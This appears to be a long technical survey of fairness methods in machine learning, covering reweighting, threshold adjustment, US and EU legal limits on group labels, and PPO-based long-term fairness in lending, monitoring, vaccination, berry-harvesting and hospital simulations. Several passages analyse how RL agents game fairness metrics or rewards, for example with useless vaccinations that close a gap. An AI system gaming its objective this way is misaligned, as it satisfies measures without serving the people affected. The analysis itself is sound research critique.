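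The simpler methods also have drawbacks. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention (2026)* tested reweighting and group DRO on a classifier of toxic comments. For all eight identity groups, both methods made the classifier less likely to rank a harmless comment that mentions the group above a toxic comment that doesn't. However, the probability of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one fell from 0.940 to 0.926 with reweighting and to 0.928 with group DRO. Group DRO also closed the gap in calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match the true frequencies, but it did so by making calibration bad for all comments. For comments outside the identity groups, the calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

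In simulations, *Reweighting is not Harmless (2026)* found that reweighting could shift errors onto smaller groups with higher base rates, which it is supposed to help. If the labels miss many of a group's true cases, as happens when doctors screen some patients less often than others, the same shift may correct for those missed cases.

### When the law allows the use of group labels

On tabular data, then, adjusting thresholds looks like the better default. But it requires knowing the group of every person the model makes a decision about. An in-training method may need group labels only during training, and sometimes only a few, as Beutel and colleagues found with 500 examples. Cruz and Hardt's result doesn't help an organisation that isn't allowed to ask applicants for their race or to act on the answer.

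Section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 seems to describe threshold adjustment exactly. The section makes it unlawful, when selecting people for employment or promotion, to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests, adjust their scores or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was banning "race norming", the practice of comparing test-takers only with others of their own race. If a hiring model's score counts as an employment-related test, an employer can't lawfully set different thresholds for men and women. Training a model for fairness and applying one threshold to everyone looks safer, but the section's wording leaves open whether such training also alters results on the basis of race or sex.

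European law also restricts which labels developers can use during training. Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", subject to exceptions (quoted in Council of European Dentists, 2026). The ban also covers data about health, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A developer therefore needs an exception before training an adversary on race.

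In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act and widened one such exception. The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and extends this permission to some other providers and users of AI. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the processing must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the developer must restrict reuse of the data and delete them once the bias has been corrected. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act leaves the GDPR as it was, apart from Article 4a and one other article.

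The deletion rule fits in-training mitigation well because a developer can collect sensitive labels for a sample, train and test the model, and then delete the labels. Race-specific thresholds would require the same information from every new applicant, so the correction would never be finished and the rule fits them badly. This is an inference from the rule's conditions, which courts may read differently.

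Some newer methods try to avoid the problem without retraining. Defrance and colleagues include OxonFair, a toolkit that can infer each person's group from other data and set thresholds by group. People then don't have to be asked their race, but the decision still depends on a guess about it, so the legal objection probably remains. *CAFP (2026)* queries the finished model twice for each person, once for each possible group, and averages the outputs, so it needs no group label at that point. This cancels the direct effect of the protected attribute, but not the effect of proxies such as postcodes.

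An in-training method avoids the objection only if the finished model works without the protected attribute. Zhang and colleagues' income classifier doesn't, because it takes sex as an input. The debiased model in their synthetic example also needs the protected attribute, since its score is above one half when the measurement $u$ is above $-1$ in group 0 and above 0 in group 1. Adversarial training gave the model a different cut-off for each group, so an employer who used it to hire people would face the same legal question as one who set the two cut-offs by hand.

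## Fairness in the reward or in the advantage: PPO for monitoring, lending and vaccination

All the methods so far treat the people they judge as a fixed population. A real lender's decisions change its future applicants, because repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it. Reinforcement learning can take this into account, since an agent learns from what happens after its decisions. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, trained PPO agents in simulations of incident monitoring, lending and vaccination. They compared a fairness penalty in the reward with one in the advantage, and both usually beat hand-written rules. Their new method, the advantage penalty, clearly beat the reward penalty in only one setting. One of the two terms it adds should have almost no effect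 on what the agent learns.

### How a fair rule can widen a gap over time

Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by one point and a default lowers it by one. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying gains 0.2 points on average from a loan, and someone with a 40% chance loses 0.2. A lender that only wants profit refuses the person with the 40% chance, but one that has to satisfy equality of opportunity may need to approve them. In a group with low scores, more of the people who would repay have low scores, so the lender can approve an equal share of them only by lowering its threshold for that group. This also leads to more defaults, and the group's average score can fall.

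Liu, Dean and colleagues described this effect in 2018 for a single round of lending. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), with mixed results for the disadvantaged group. According to Srinivasan's summary in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020), the equal-opportunity lender gave that group many more loans than the profit-maximising lender did, but the credit gap between the groups widened.

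The simulations also showed that a lender that equalised true positive rates at every step still had unequal rates over the whole run. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example using approval rates. At one step, a bank refuses its only blue applicant and all 100 red ones. At the next, it approves all 100 blue applicants and the only red one. The approval rates match at both steps, yet overall the bank approved 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones.

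A fixed dataset would reveal neither problem. It contains no later rounds, and it usually records repayment only for people who got a loan.

### Three PPO agents and a constrained rival

Let $\Delta_t$ be the fairness gap at step $t$, calculated from everything that has happened so far, and let $\omega$ be the largest gap the designer will tolerate. Yu and colleagues trained three kinds of PPO agent:

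- **G-PPO** ("greedy") maximises the ordinary reward and ignores fairness.
- **R-PPO** subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, in some version of $\zeta\max(0,\Delta_t-\omega)$, where $\zeta$ is a weight.
- **A-PPO** keeps the ordinary reward and changes the advantage that PPO calculates from it.

(A designer can also put the penalty directly into the PPO loss, as in the harvesting game and simulated hospital of the next section.)

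Yu and colleagues have two objections to a penalty in the reward. The designer has to choose the penalty's weight, and the choice may be hard to justify. The agent may also exploit the combined reward, for instance by avoiding penalties without doing its job. They describe A-PPO as changing how the agent optimises instead of what it optimises.

They also compared these agents with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which treats fairness as a limit. The designer defines a cost $C_t$ for each step, and the algorithm looks for the policy that solves

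$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t C_t\Bigr]\le\delta.$$

At each update, CPO searches near the current policy for one with higher expected reward that keeps the estimated cost below $\delta$. Yu and colleagues object that constrained methods can take much longer to train than PPO, and that the policy may still violate the constraint often after limited training.

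A-PPO replaces the usual advantage $\hat A_t$ with

$$\hat A^{\text{fair}}_t=\beta_0\hat A_t+\beta_1\min(0,\ \omega-\Delta_t)+\beta_2\,\mathbb 1[\Delta_t>\omega]\,\min(0,\ \Delta_t-\Delta_{t+1}).$$

The $\beta_1$ term penalises the size of the gap. It is zero while the gap is within the tolerance $\omega$ and negative above it. The $\beta_2$ term penalises growth in the gap, but only when the gap exceeds the tolerance, because the indicator $\mathbb 1[\Delta_t>\omega]$ is 0 otherwise.

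Suppose an action has an ordinary advantage of 0.5, the gap rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the tolerance is 0.05 and all three weights are 1. The level term is $0.05-0.20=-0.15$ and the growth term is $0.20-0.25=-0.05$, so the new advantage is $0.5-0.15-0.05=0.30$. If the gap had fallen to 0.15 instead, the growth term would have been zero and the advantage 0.35, because A-PPO applies no growth penalty when the gap narrows but adds no bonus either.

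The design comes from control theory, where engineers show that a system is stable by finding a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that keeps shrinking until the system reaches its target. Here the fairness gap serves as the Lyapunov function.

A-PPO still requires the designer to choose weights, and there are four numbers to set, $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\omega$, instead of two. Yu and colleagues used weights of 0.05, 0.32 and 0.63 for monitoring, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for lending, and 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25 for vaccination. These weights are as hard to justify in advance as a penalty weight in the reward.

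### What each term does to the policy gradient

This analysis of the formula suggests that the agent learns much about fairness only from the growth term. Yu and colleagues do not report this as a finding.

PPO raises or lowers the probability of an action in proportion to its advantage. The level term depends on the gap before the agent acts, so it is the same for every action the agent could take. With a gap of 0.20, a lending agent loses 0.15 if it approves the applicant and 0.15 if it refuses. The penalty gives it no reason to prefer either. Writing $b(s)$ for the level term in state $s$, its average contribution to the policy gradient is

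$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The level term therefore acts like a baseline, a quantity that one can subtract from every action's advantage without changing the direction of learning on average. PPO already subtracts one, the critic's estimate of the state's value.

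This holds exactly at the start of each update, when the new and old policies are the same and clipping has no effect. Later in the update, the level term can matter, because the sign of the advantage determines which clipping limit applies. For instance, subtracting 0.15 from an advantage of 0.10 makes it negative. Finite batches also add noise that doesn't cancel exactly. Neither effect specifically steers the agent towards fairer actions. Training A-PPO without the level term would test this, but Yu and colleagues don't report such a run.

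The growth term does distinguish between actions, but it measures only the change in the gap over one step. If a refusal raises the gap from 0.20 to 0.25 and the gap stays there for ten steps, the growth term deducts 0.05 once. A reward penalty with a weight of 1 deducts an extra 0.05 at each of the ten steps, or 0.5 in total before discounting. The later penalties lower the return from the original refusal, and R-PPO's critic learns to predict that return.

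Because A-PPO looks only one step ahead, it can even discourage a fair plan. An agent might vaccinate several people in one community to stop an outbreak from reaching another, which widens the gap at first but narrows it later. A-PPO penalises the early steps without crediting the later ones, whereas R-PPO can in principle learn that the later improvement outweighs the early penalty. Xu and colleagues also criticise A-PPO's short horizon, but they don't make the point about the level term.

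The growth term also tends to shrink during a run, because the gap is calculated over all decisions so far and each new decision changes it less. If a lender has approved all ten of a group's repayers, refusing the eleventh lowers the group's rate by 9 percentage points. After 1,000 such approvals, one refusal lowers it by only 0.1 points. Yu and colleagues rescaled each term for lending and vaccination, which may offset some of this.

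With a short horizon, however, the agent gets the penalty immediately and doesn't depend on a critic's long-range predictions, which are noisy and take time to learn. A-PPO could therefore learn faster than R-PPO when a decision's immediate effect on the gap reliably predicts its later effect.

### Three simulations

Yu and colleagues took the monitoring and lending environments from D'Amour and colleagues and the vaccination environment from related work on treating disease in social networks.

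| | Monitoring | Lending | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision at each step | Divide 6 units of attention among 5 or 10 sites | Approve or refuse one applicant | Vaccinate one person or nobody |
| Ordinary reward | Incidents found, minus a quarter of those missed | Change in the bank's cash | Share of people not infected |
| Fairness gap | Largest difference between sites in the share of incidents found | Difference between groups in the share of repayers approved | Difference between communities in vaccinations per new infection |
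| Hand-written rules | Greedy | Greedy; equal opportunity | Random; most connected person |

They ran CPO in all three. Their results are mostly graphs, so the comparisons below rank the agents but don't give the sizes of the differences.

**Monitoring.** Each site has its own incident rate, and one unit of attention can find at most one incident. Each unit also lowers the site's future rate by 0.1, while the rate at a site that gets no attention rises by 0.1. The greedy rule estimates each site's rate and places every unit where it is most likely to find an incident.

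With five sites, all the PPO agents scored higher than the greedy rule. R-PPO and A-PPO scored about the same, and both beat G-PPO, but the score included the fairness term, so their lead doesn't show that fairness helped them find more incidents. G-PPO was the least fair. Yu and colleagues describe the greedy rule as the fairest by the end of a run and R-PPO and A-PPO as more consistent throughout, although in one caption they rank every trained agent as fairer than the greedy rule.

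CPO scored poorly because it drove the incident rates to zero early on. The simulation rewards an agent for finding incidents, so the agent scores higher if it lets enough of them continue to occur. Outside the simulation, preventing incidents would usually count as success.

The greedy rule collapsed with ten sites because it tends to concentrate on one site at a time. Six units at one site lower that site's rate by 0.6, while the rate at each neglected site rises by 0.1. With five sites, those rises add up to 0.4, so the total falls, but with ten they add up to 0.9 and the total rises. Spreading the six units over six sites would lower the total by 0.2, as long as none of those sites' rates had already reached zero.

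This was A-PPO's best result. It earned significantly more than R-PPO and was fairer. CPO matched it on fairness and earned more early in the run, but took two to three times as long to train. The collapsed greedy rule was still fairer than R-PPO and G-PPO, probably because it missed most incidents at every site, which is another form of levelling down.

**Lending.** Applicants from two groups arrive one at a time with credit scores from 1 to 7. The disadvantaged group starts with a lower average score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. The greedy rule maximises profit. The equal-opportunity rule maximises profit while equalising true positive rates. It is given the true distribution of scores in each group and the exact probability of repayment at each score, whereas the PPO agents observe only the applicant's score and group.

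The equal-opportunity rule was the fairest. A-PPO earned more and came fairly close on fairness without the rule's privileged information. A-PPO was the best of the PPO agents, but its lead over R-PPO was smaller than in the ten-site monitoring task. CPO was among the fairest but failed to make a profit.

Apart from CPO, every agent with a fairness constraint earned more than the unconstrained ones. Yu and colleagues explain that profit roughly followed the number of loans, and the constrained agents lent more. This doesn't mean that a constraint raises the highest possible profit, because G-PPO could have adopted A-PPO's policy and earned the same money. It must have settled on a worse policy. The fairness term seems to have led the other agents to approve applicants whom G-PPO began rejecting too early. Better exploration might have had the same effect without a fairness term.

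The fairness gap in this simulation also depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid. Outside a simulation, a bank wouldn't know this, so it would have to estimate the missing outcomes before using A-PPO or R-PPO in this form.

In the vaccination task, the population is the Karate Club network, a small friendship network that researchers often use to test methods. At each step, a healthy person has a 50% chance of infection with one infected neighbour and a 75% chance with two. The best-connected member is infected first, the disease spreads for one step, and the agent then has 20 steps to respond. The two groups are communities that an algorithm finds by removing the links that lie on the largest number of shortest paths between members. They are not protected groups in the usual sense.

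All the PPO agents did better than the random rule and the rule that vaccinates people with the most neighbours. A-PPO and R-PPO were equally fair here, and R-PPO's reward was, if anything, slightly higher. The fairness gap grew steadily under G-PPO and the most-neighbours rule. CPO was one of the fairest agents but had the lowest reward.

The fairness measure can be exploited because it counts vaccinations given, not people protected. The agent may vaccinate the same person again or someone already infected, neither of which helps. If two communities have had the same number of infections and one has received two fewer doses, giving that community two useless doses would close the gap. Yu and colleagues warn that the best way to shrink their measure may not be socially acceptable.

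### Looking beyond the next step

Xu and colleagues' method, ELBERT-PO, changes the advantage but takes the whole future into account. For each group $g$, it adds up the discounted "supply" $S_g$, such as loans to people who would repay, and the discounted "demand" $D_g$, such as all applicants who would repay. The group's long-term benefit rate is $S_g/D_g$, which weighs every applicant equally no matter when they apply. With two groups, the agent maximises its return minus $\alpha$ times the squared difference between their rates.

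A ratio of two sums is not itself a sum of rewards over time, so a standard critic can't estimate it, and standard constrained methods don't apply directly. Xu and colleagues get around this with the quotient rule:

$$\nabla\frac{S_g}{D_g}=\frac{\nabla S_g}{D_g}-\frac{S_g\,\nabla D_g}{D_g^2}.$$

Supply and demand are each ordinary sums, so PPO can train a critic for each and calculate an advantage from it. With two groups, this means five critics, including the usual one for the reward. Writing $A^S_g$ and $A^D_g$ for the advantages in supply and demand, and $h$ for the squared difference between the benefit rates $z_1$ and $z_2$, the new advantage is

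$$A^{\text{fair}}_t=A_t-\alpha\sum_g\frac{\partial h}{\partial z_g}\left[\frac{A^S_g}{D_g}-\frac{S_g\,A^D_g}{D_g^2}\right].$$

Suppose a bank's policy gives loans to 60 of 100 blue repayers and 30 of 100 green ones, so the rates are 0.6 and 0.3. An action that leads to one more loan to green repayers than average, with no change in demand, gets a bonus of $\alpha\times0.6\times\frac1{100}=0.006\alpha$. Apart from discounting, the bonus is the same even if the loan comes many steps later. A-PPO would give no bonus.

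The formula can also reward a harmful action. If an action leads to one fewer creditworthy green applicant, but the bank would have refused that person anyway, the green rate rises and the action earns a bonus of $0.0018\alpha$. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could narrow the gap by reducing the number of qualified applicants, and show how to add a term that prevents this. In their lending runs, the number of qualified applicants fell only slightly.

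The ELBERT-PO experiments included new runs of G-PPO, R-PPO and A-PPO for comparison. In lending, ELBERT-PO kept a high reward with a gap of 0.02, which was 87.5% smaller than G-PPO's and over 75% smaller than R-PPO's and A-PPO's. In a harder version of the vaccination task, where recovered people can catch the disease again, R-PPO matched ELBERT-PO's gap of 0.01 but had a much lower reward, and A-PPO had a larger gap. In a harder version of monitoring, which penalises missed incidents and gives no reward for finding them, ELBERT-PO had both the smallest gap and the highest reward.

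These reruns also weaken some of the original evidence. In the unmodified vaccination task, ELBERT-PO, R-PPO and A-PPO all reached about the same small gap. In the five-site monitoring task, even G-PPO had a gap of only about 0.05. Neither task was difficult enough to show which fairness method was better.

The comparison may be unfair to A-PPO, though. Xu and colleagues weighted the growth term 0.15 times as heavily as the ordinary advantage, while Yu and colleagues had weighted it about 13 times as heavily in monitoring. The two studies used different environments and scaling, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a larger weight might have reduced A-PPO's gap.

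ELBERT-PO narrowed the gaps differently in each task. In lending, the benefit rates of both groups rose. In vaccination, the disadvantaged community got more doses and the advantaged one fewer. In monitoring, much of the change came from fewer incidents at the worst-served site and more at the best-served one, so part of the improvement in fairness came from making the best-served site worse off. A larger $\alpha$ raised the reward in lending, lowered it in vaccination and made no difference in the original monitoring task, so there was no consistent trade-off between fairness and reward.

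### Changing the rewards and observations

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, change what PPO learns from rather than PPO itself. A bisimulation metric measures how much two situations differ by adding the difference in immediate reward to the discounted difference in what tends to happen next. They prove that the difference in expected return between a member of one group and a member of another is at most the bisimulation distance between them, so if training reduces that distance to zero, the two have the same expected return.

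Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' algorithm collects data with the current policy and matches people who hold similar ranks within their own groups. It then learns a correction to the reward that makes matched people's rewards more alike. It also adjusts the observations, for example by overriding some applicants' credit scores, so that the groups' futures look more alike to the agent. Ordinary PPO then trains on the altered rewards and observations. They report that this beat strong baselines on simulated lending and college admissions.

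This is close to the reward engineering that Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid, except that the algorithm learns the correction instead of a person choosing it. Defining fairness as equal returns also needs care. In lending, the reward is the bank's profit, so the bank would expect to earn the same from both groups, but their approval rates or amounts of debt could still differ. Increasing one group's credit scores before applying a single rule also raises the same legal question as giving each group its own threshold.

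### Fair now or fair later

Long-term fairness can require unfair treatment at the start. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) computes lending policies for a population that starts with real credit-score distributions. The groups' chances of getting and repaying a loan differ widely for the first 20 steps but end up close together. The eventual result may be little comfort to people refused in those early steps. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues deliberately accept such early unfairness and let the policy learn how the population responds as it goes along.

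*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) tries to balance short-term and long-term fairness. It measures long-term unfairness as the difference between groups in how much their qualifications are likely to improve, and separates the policy's direct effect on this difference from indirect and spurious effects. The direct effect is closely linked to short-term fairness in the benefits people receive from decisions, so an agent can optimize for both together.

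A population that reaches parity may not stay there. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) studies a simple model in which two groups start with equal advantages. The groups are equal on average in the long run, but chance repeatedly separates them temporarily. If one group has even a small advantage from its social connections, the separation can persist. On this view, a designer can't remove a fairness constraint once the gap has closed without risking that it reopens.

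### When refused people stop applying

Yu and colleagues' simulations all fix in advance how people respond to decisions. In their lending simulation, a group that gets few loans keeps applying as often as before. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a simulator in which approvals encourage a group to apply again and long periods of refusal discourage it. Wealthier groups also apply more. The simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on the Adult data, and the men start wealthier.

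Palit and colleagues trained agents with a policy-gradient method that is simpler than PPO and accounts for the population's response. One agent maximised profit alone. Another was penalised for the gap in true positive rates, which should be equal under equality of opportunity, and another for the gap in average wealth. Each penalty's weight was a Lagrange multiplier, so it fell once the gap had closed. The table shows averages over ten runs, each with 3,000 episodes of lending after training.

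| Agent | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 ± 0.19 | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 |
| Equal-opportunity penalty | 7.44 ± 0.41 | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 |
| Wealth-gap penalty | 4.91 ± 0.58 | 47 ± 82 | 1.05 |

The equal-opportunity agent closed its gap in true positive rates early. The penalty's weight then fell to its minimum, and the agent behaved almost like the one that maximised profit. Men filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. Treating applicants equally did not help women who had stopped applying, and the share of women who got a loan in each episode eventually fell to 1.8%.

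The wealth-gap penalty continued to have an effect because differences in applications kept reopening the gap. With the penalty, nearly everyone in both groups got at least one loan, whereas the equal-opportunity agents gave none to between 15% and 26% of each group. The penalty reduced profit by about a third, which Palit and colleagues call modest, though many lenders would not.

They also describe the equal-opportunity result as the same delayed harm that Liu, Dean and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues had found, but the mechanism is different. In the earlier simulations, the equal-opportunity lender widened the credit gap by making loans that people couldn't repay. In Eutopia, a default costs the borrower nothing, so this kind of harm can't occur. The equal-opportunity agent was ineffective there rather than harmful, since it left roughly the same wealth gap as the profit-only agent.

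Default costs borrowers nothing in Eutopia, so an agent can lend widely without making any of them poorer, which also favours the wealth-gap penalty. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for simulating how unfairness develops in deployed systems, warns that such results are only as valid as the model of the environment. Adding a realistic cost of default to Eutopia would show whether the penalty still closes the gap when some loans make borrowers poorer.

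## Fairness penalties in the PPO loss: a harvesting game and a simulated hospital

A designer can also leave the reward and the advantage unchanged and subtract the fairness gap from the PPO objective. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* with an algorithm called Fair-PPO, which they tested in a berry-harvesting game and a simulated hospital. In the hospital, one version narrowed the gap between impaired and unimpaired patients by 22% but treated 35% fewer patients. It is doubtful that the penalty caused either change, because the published formula gives the policy almost no information about which actions are fair, and the number of patients treated by ordinary PPO differs by more than 35% between the paper's two hospital tables.

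### Fairness between agents that earn rewards

The criteria at the loan desk compare decisions about people, but in a game with several agents it is natural to compare what each agent earns. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues note in an earlier paper, *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, that fairness in human society often means comparing disadvantaged groups with privileged ones. Fair-PPO therefore gives some agents a protected attribute and adapts three of the loan desk's criteria to rewards.

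Let $J_i$ be agent $i$'s expected total reward over an episode. Let $N_1$ be the group with the protected attribute, $N_0$ the group without it, and a bar the average over a group. Demographic parity requires the two groups to have the same average, and the fairness gap is

$$\Delta_{DP}=\bigl|\bar J_{N_1}-\bar J_{N_0}\bigr|.$$

Only the averages have to match, so one agent with a huge reward could make up for several others in its group that get nothing.

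Conditional statistical parity makes the same comparison among agents that share a legitimate factor, such as a preference for one colour of berry, and adds up the gaps:

$$\Delta_{CSP}=\sum_v\bigl|\bar J_{N_1\cap N_v}-\bar J_{N_0\cap N_v}\bigr|,$$

where $N_v$ is the set of agents with value $v$. Suppose a fast agent that likes red berries collects 20 and a slow one 10, while a fast agent that likes blue berries collects 10 and a slow one 20. Fast and slow agents both average 15, so demographic parity holds, but the conditional gap is $10+10=20$.

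For counterfactual fairness, the designer runs a second game in which every agent's attribute is flipped and compares each agent with itself:

$$\Delta_{CF}=\sum_i\bigl|J_i(\pi)-J_i(\pi')\bigr|.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agents' joint policy in the first game and $\pi'$ is their joint policy in the second. In a simulation, the program is the causal model that this criterion requires, so the designer can run it twice.

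### The penalty

Fair-PPO maximises the usual PPO objective minus a penalty:

$$L_t=L^{\text{clip}}_t-c_1L^{VF}_t+c_2S[\pi_\theta](s_t)-\lambda L^{\text{fair}}_t.$$

The first three terms are the clipped objective, the critic's error and the entropy bonus. For demographic parity, the penalty is

$$L^{\text{fair}}_t=\alpha\,\bigl|\bar G_{N_1}(\tau)-\bar G_{N_0}(\tau)\bigr|+\beta\,\bigl|\bar V_{N_1}(s_t)-\bar V_{N_0}(s_t)\bigr|.$$

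$\bar G$ is the average total reward that a group collected in the last episode, $\tau$. $\bar V$ is the average of the critic's estimates of the reward that the group's agents will collect from the current state onwards. La Malfa and colleagues call the $\bar G$ part retrospective and the $\bar V$ part prospective. They added the prospective part because past rewards alone may be a poor guide early in training or when outcomes are highly random.

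Suppose fast agents collected 20 berries each in the last episode and slow agents 14, and the critic now predicts 18 and 15. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the penalty is $0.5\times6+0.5\times3=4.5$. In their experiments, La Malfa and colleagues normalised both gaps first and tried five values from 0 to 1 for each of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, giving 25 combinations. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to zero gives ordinary PPO.

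### How much of the penalty reaches the policy

PPO improves a policy by following the gradient of its objective, so a penalty can influence the policy only if its value depends on the policy's parameters $\theta$. The retrospective part has zero gradient because it uses the last episode's 20 and 14 berries, which are already fixed when the update begins. Subtracting it lowers the objective by the same amount for every $\theta$, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

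To reduce the expected gap, training has to make unfair episodes less likely. With $D(\tau)$ for the gap in an episode, the gradient it needs is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[D(\tau)]=\mathbb E\Bigl[D(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

Moving against this gradient lowers the probability of actions that tend to occur in episodes with large gaps. A penalty in the reward has this effect automatically, because PPO multiplies these log-probability gradients by an advantage it calculates from the reward. Subtracting the recorded gap from the finished objective skips this multiplication.

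The prospective part does depend on trainable parameters, but they are the critic's. The easiest way to shrink this part is to make the critic's predictions more alike, whether or not the agents' rewards become more alike. Suppose slow agents really collect 10 berries and fast agents 20, and the critic holds one number for each group. With $c_1=0.5$ and $\lambda\beta=1$, it minimises

$$0.5(v_1-10)^2+0.5(v_0-20)^2+|v_0-v_1|,$$

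and the best predictions are 11 and 19. The predicted gap has fallen from 10 to 8, and the agents play exactly as before.

A distorted critic can still influence the policy through the advantages. If the penalty raises the critic's estimates equally in every state, the effect cancels out on average, like that of the level term in A-PPO. If it raises some estimates more than others, actions that lead to the states with the larger increases will look better than they are, whether or not they are fair. If the policy and the critic share layers, adjusting the critic's predictions also changes the probabilities of actions, though not necessarily in favor of fair ones. The equations use $\theta$ for the parameters of both, so it is unclear whether any layers are shared.

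La Malfa and colleagues describe calculating both gaps after each episode and adding them to the objective. If their program adds them as plain numbers, neither part has a gradient, and Fair-PPO is the same as ordinary PPO. If the program instead feeds the gap into the reward or the advantage, it could make the policy fairer, but by a different method from the published one. So the equation can't explain a fairer policy, though the released code might still produce one. The equation also implies that with $\beta=0$, Fair-PPO should differ from PPO only by chance, which can be checked against the results.

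### Harvesting berries

The first test used a version of Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which agents move around a grid of berry bushes. One group prefers red berries and the other blue. Agents can eat berries, ripen them, change a bush's colour or block other agents. A colour spreads faster when more bushes have it, so each group benefits from converting bushes early. The protected attribute is slowness. Half of the agents in each group can move every turn, while the others can move only every second turn.

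La Malfa and colleagues trained one policy for fast agents and another for slow ones over 1,000 games, then tested them on 500 more. They compared Fair-PPO with two earlier methods that also use PPO. FEN, proposed by Jiang and Lu (2019) in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, rewards agents for keeping close to the average. SOTO, proposed by Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, maximises a single score that rates the agents' rewards as a whole.

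Several settings of Fair-PPO had a smaller gap between fast and slow agents than PPO did, and the fairer settings generally earned less. In an example from the fairest cluster, agents spent most of their effort ripening bushes, which helps others collect berries, while in one from the least fair cluster they concentrated on eating. Fair-PPO and SOTO offered about the same balance between fairness and reward. FEN had the smallest gap, but its agents ate berries until none were left, and their rewards were far lower and less evenly spread across individuals.

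Earlier runs of the same game have separate figures for fast and slow agents. The table shows the four fairest settings by demographic parity, with changes in reward relative to PPO.

| Setting | Fast agents' rewards | Slow agents' rewards | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$, $\beta=0.25$ | −56% | −53% | 0.23 |
| $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.5$ | −52% | −50% | 0.26 |
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=1$ | −47% | −47% | 0.29 |
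| $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.25$ | −45% | −44% | 0.29 |

This is worse than ordinary levelling down, because the slow agents lost about half their rewards too. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, both groups lost 47%, so the fast agents' proportional lead didn't shrink. If fast agents had been collecting 20 berries and slow ones 14, they would now collect 10.6 and 7.4. The gap would fall from 6 berries to 3.2 only because both groups collect fewer berries. Even in the fairest setting, the ratio of fast agents' rewards to slow agents' fell by only about 6%. The earlier runs cut the gap by up to 50–60%, roughly the same proportion as the agents' loss of reward.

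Larger penalties didn't reliably shrink the gap. The fairest setting had no retrospective penalty and the smallest non-zero prospective one. The best of 24 settings would probably look better than a single run of PPO even if the penalty had no effect.

Counterfactual fairness was harder to improve. The test compared games in which no agent was slow with games in which all were, and Fair-PPO beat PPO only with high values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One explanation is that fast and slow agents never played in the same game, so neither group could change its behaviour to help the other. The fairest setting had a counterfactual gap of 0.25 and cut rewards by 38% for fast agents and 42% for slow ones. Another setting, with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.75$, had a gap of 0.41 but raised rewards by 5% for fast agents and 18% for slow ones.

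### A hospital that treats a third of its patients

The second test, HospitalSim, is La Malfa and colleagues' own simulation. Three hundred patients arrive during a twelve-hour day, and three learning agents manage them:

- The triage router sends each patient to one of six wards. The specialised ward may be busy, while a backup ward may be faster but earns the router less.
- The escort dispatcher assigns nurses and robots to patients who need help moving around.
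- The doctor manager moves doctors between wards to clear queues.

The protected attribute is a physical impairment that slows patients down and means they need an escort. Waiting lowers a patient's reward by an amount that depends on the patient's priority. The fairness gap is therefore between patients, who aren't learning agents. This adds another difficulty for the prospective penalty, because $V$ in the equation is a learning agent's estimate of its own future reward. The method needs a separate estimate of each patient's future reward, which the equation doesn't define.

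La Malfa and colleagues trained the agents for 2,000 simulated days and tested them on 500. The fourth column below shows the gap divided by the number of patients treated.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in rewards | Gap per 100 treated | Specialised ward | Backup ward | Wrong ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 6.4 | 6.0% | 38.2% | 55.8% |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.5$ | 105.84 | 6.62 | 6.3 | 6.0% | 37.1% | 56.9% |
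| Fair-PPO, $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.25$ | 105.74 | 6.98 | 6.6 | 6.0% | 44.9% | 49.0% |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$ | 68.69 | 5.31 | 7.7 | 3.8% | 43.8% | 52.4% |
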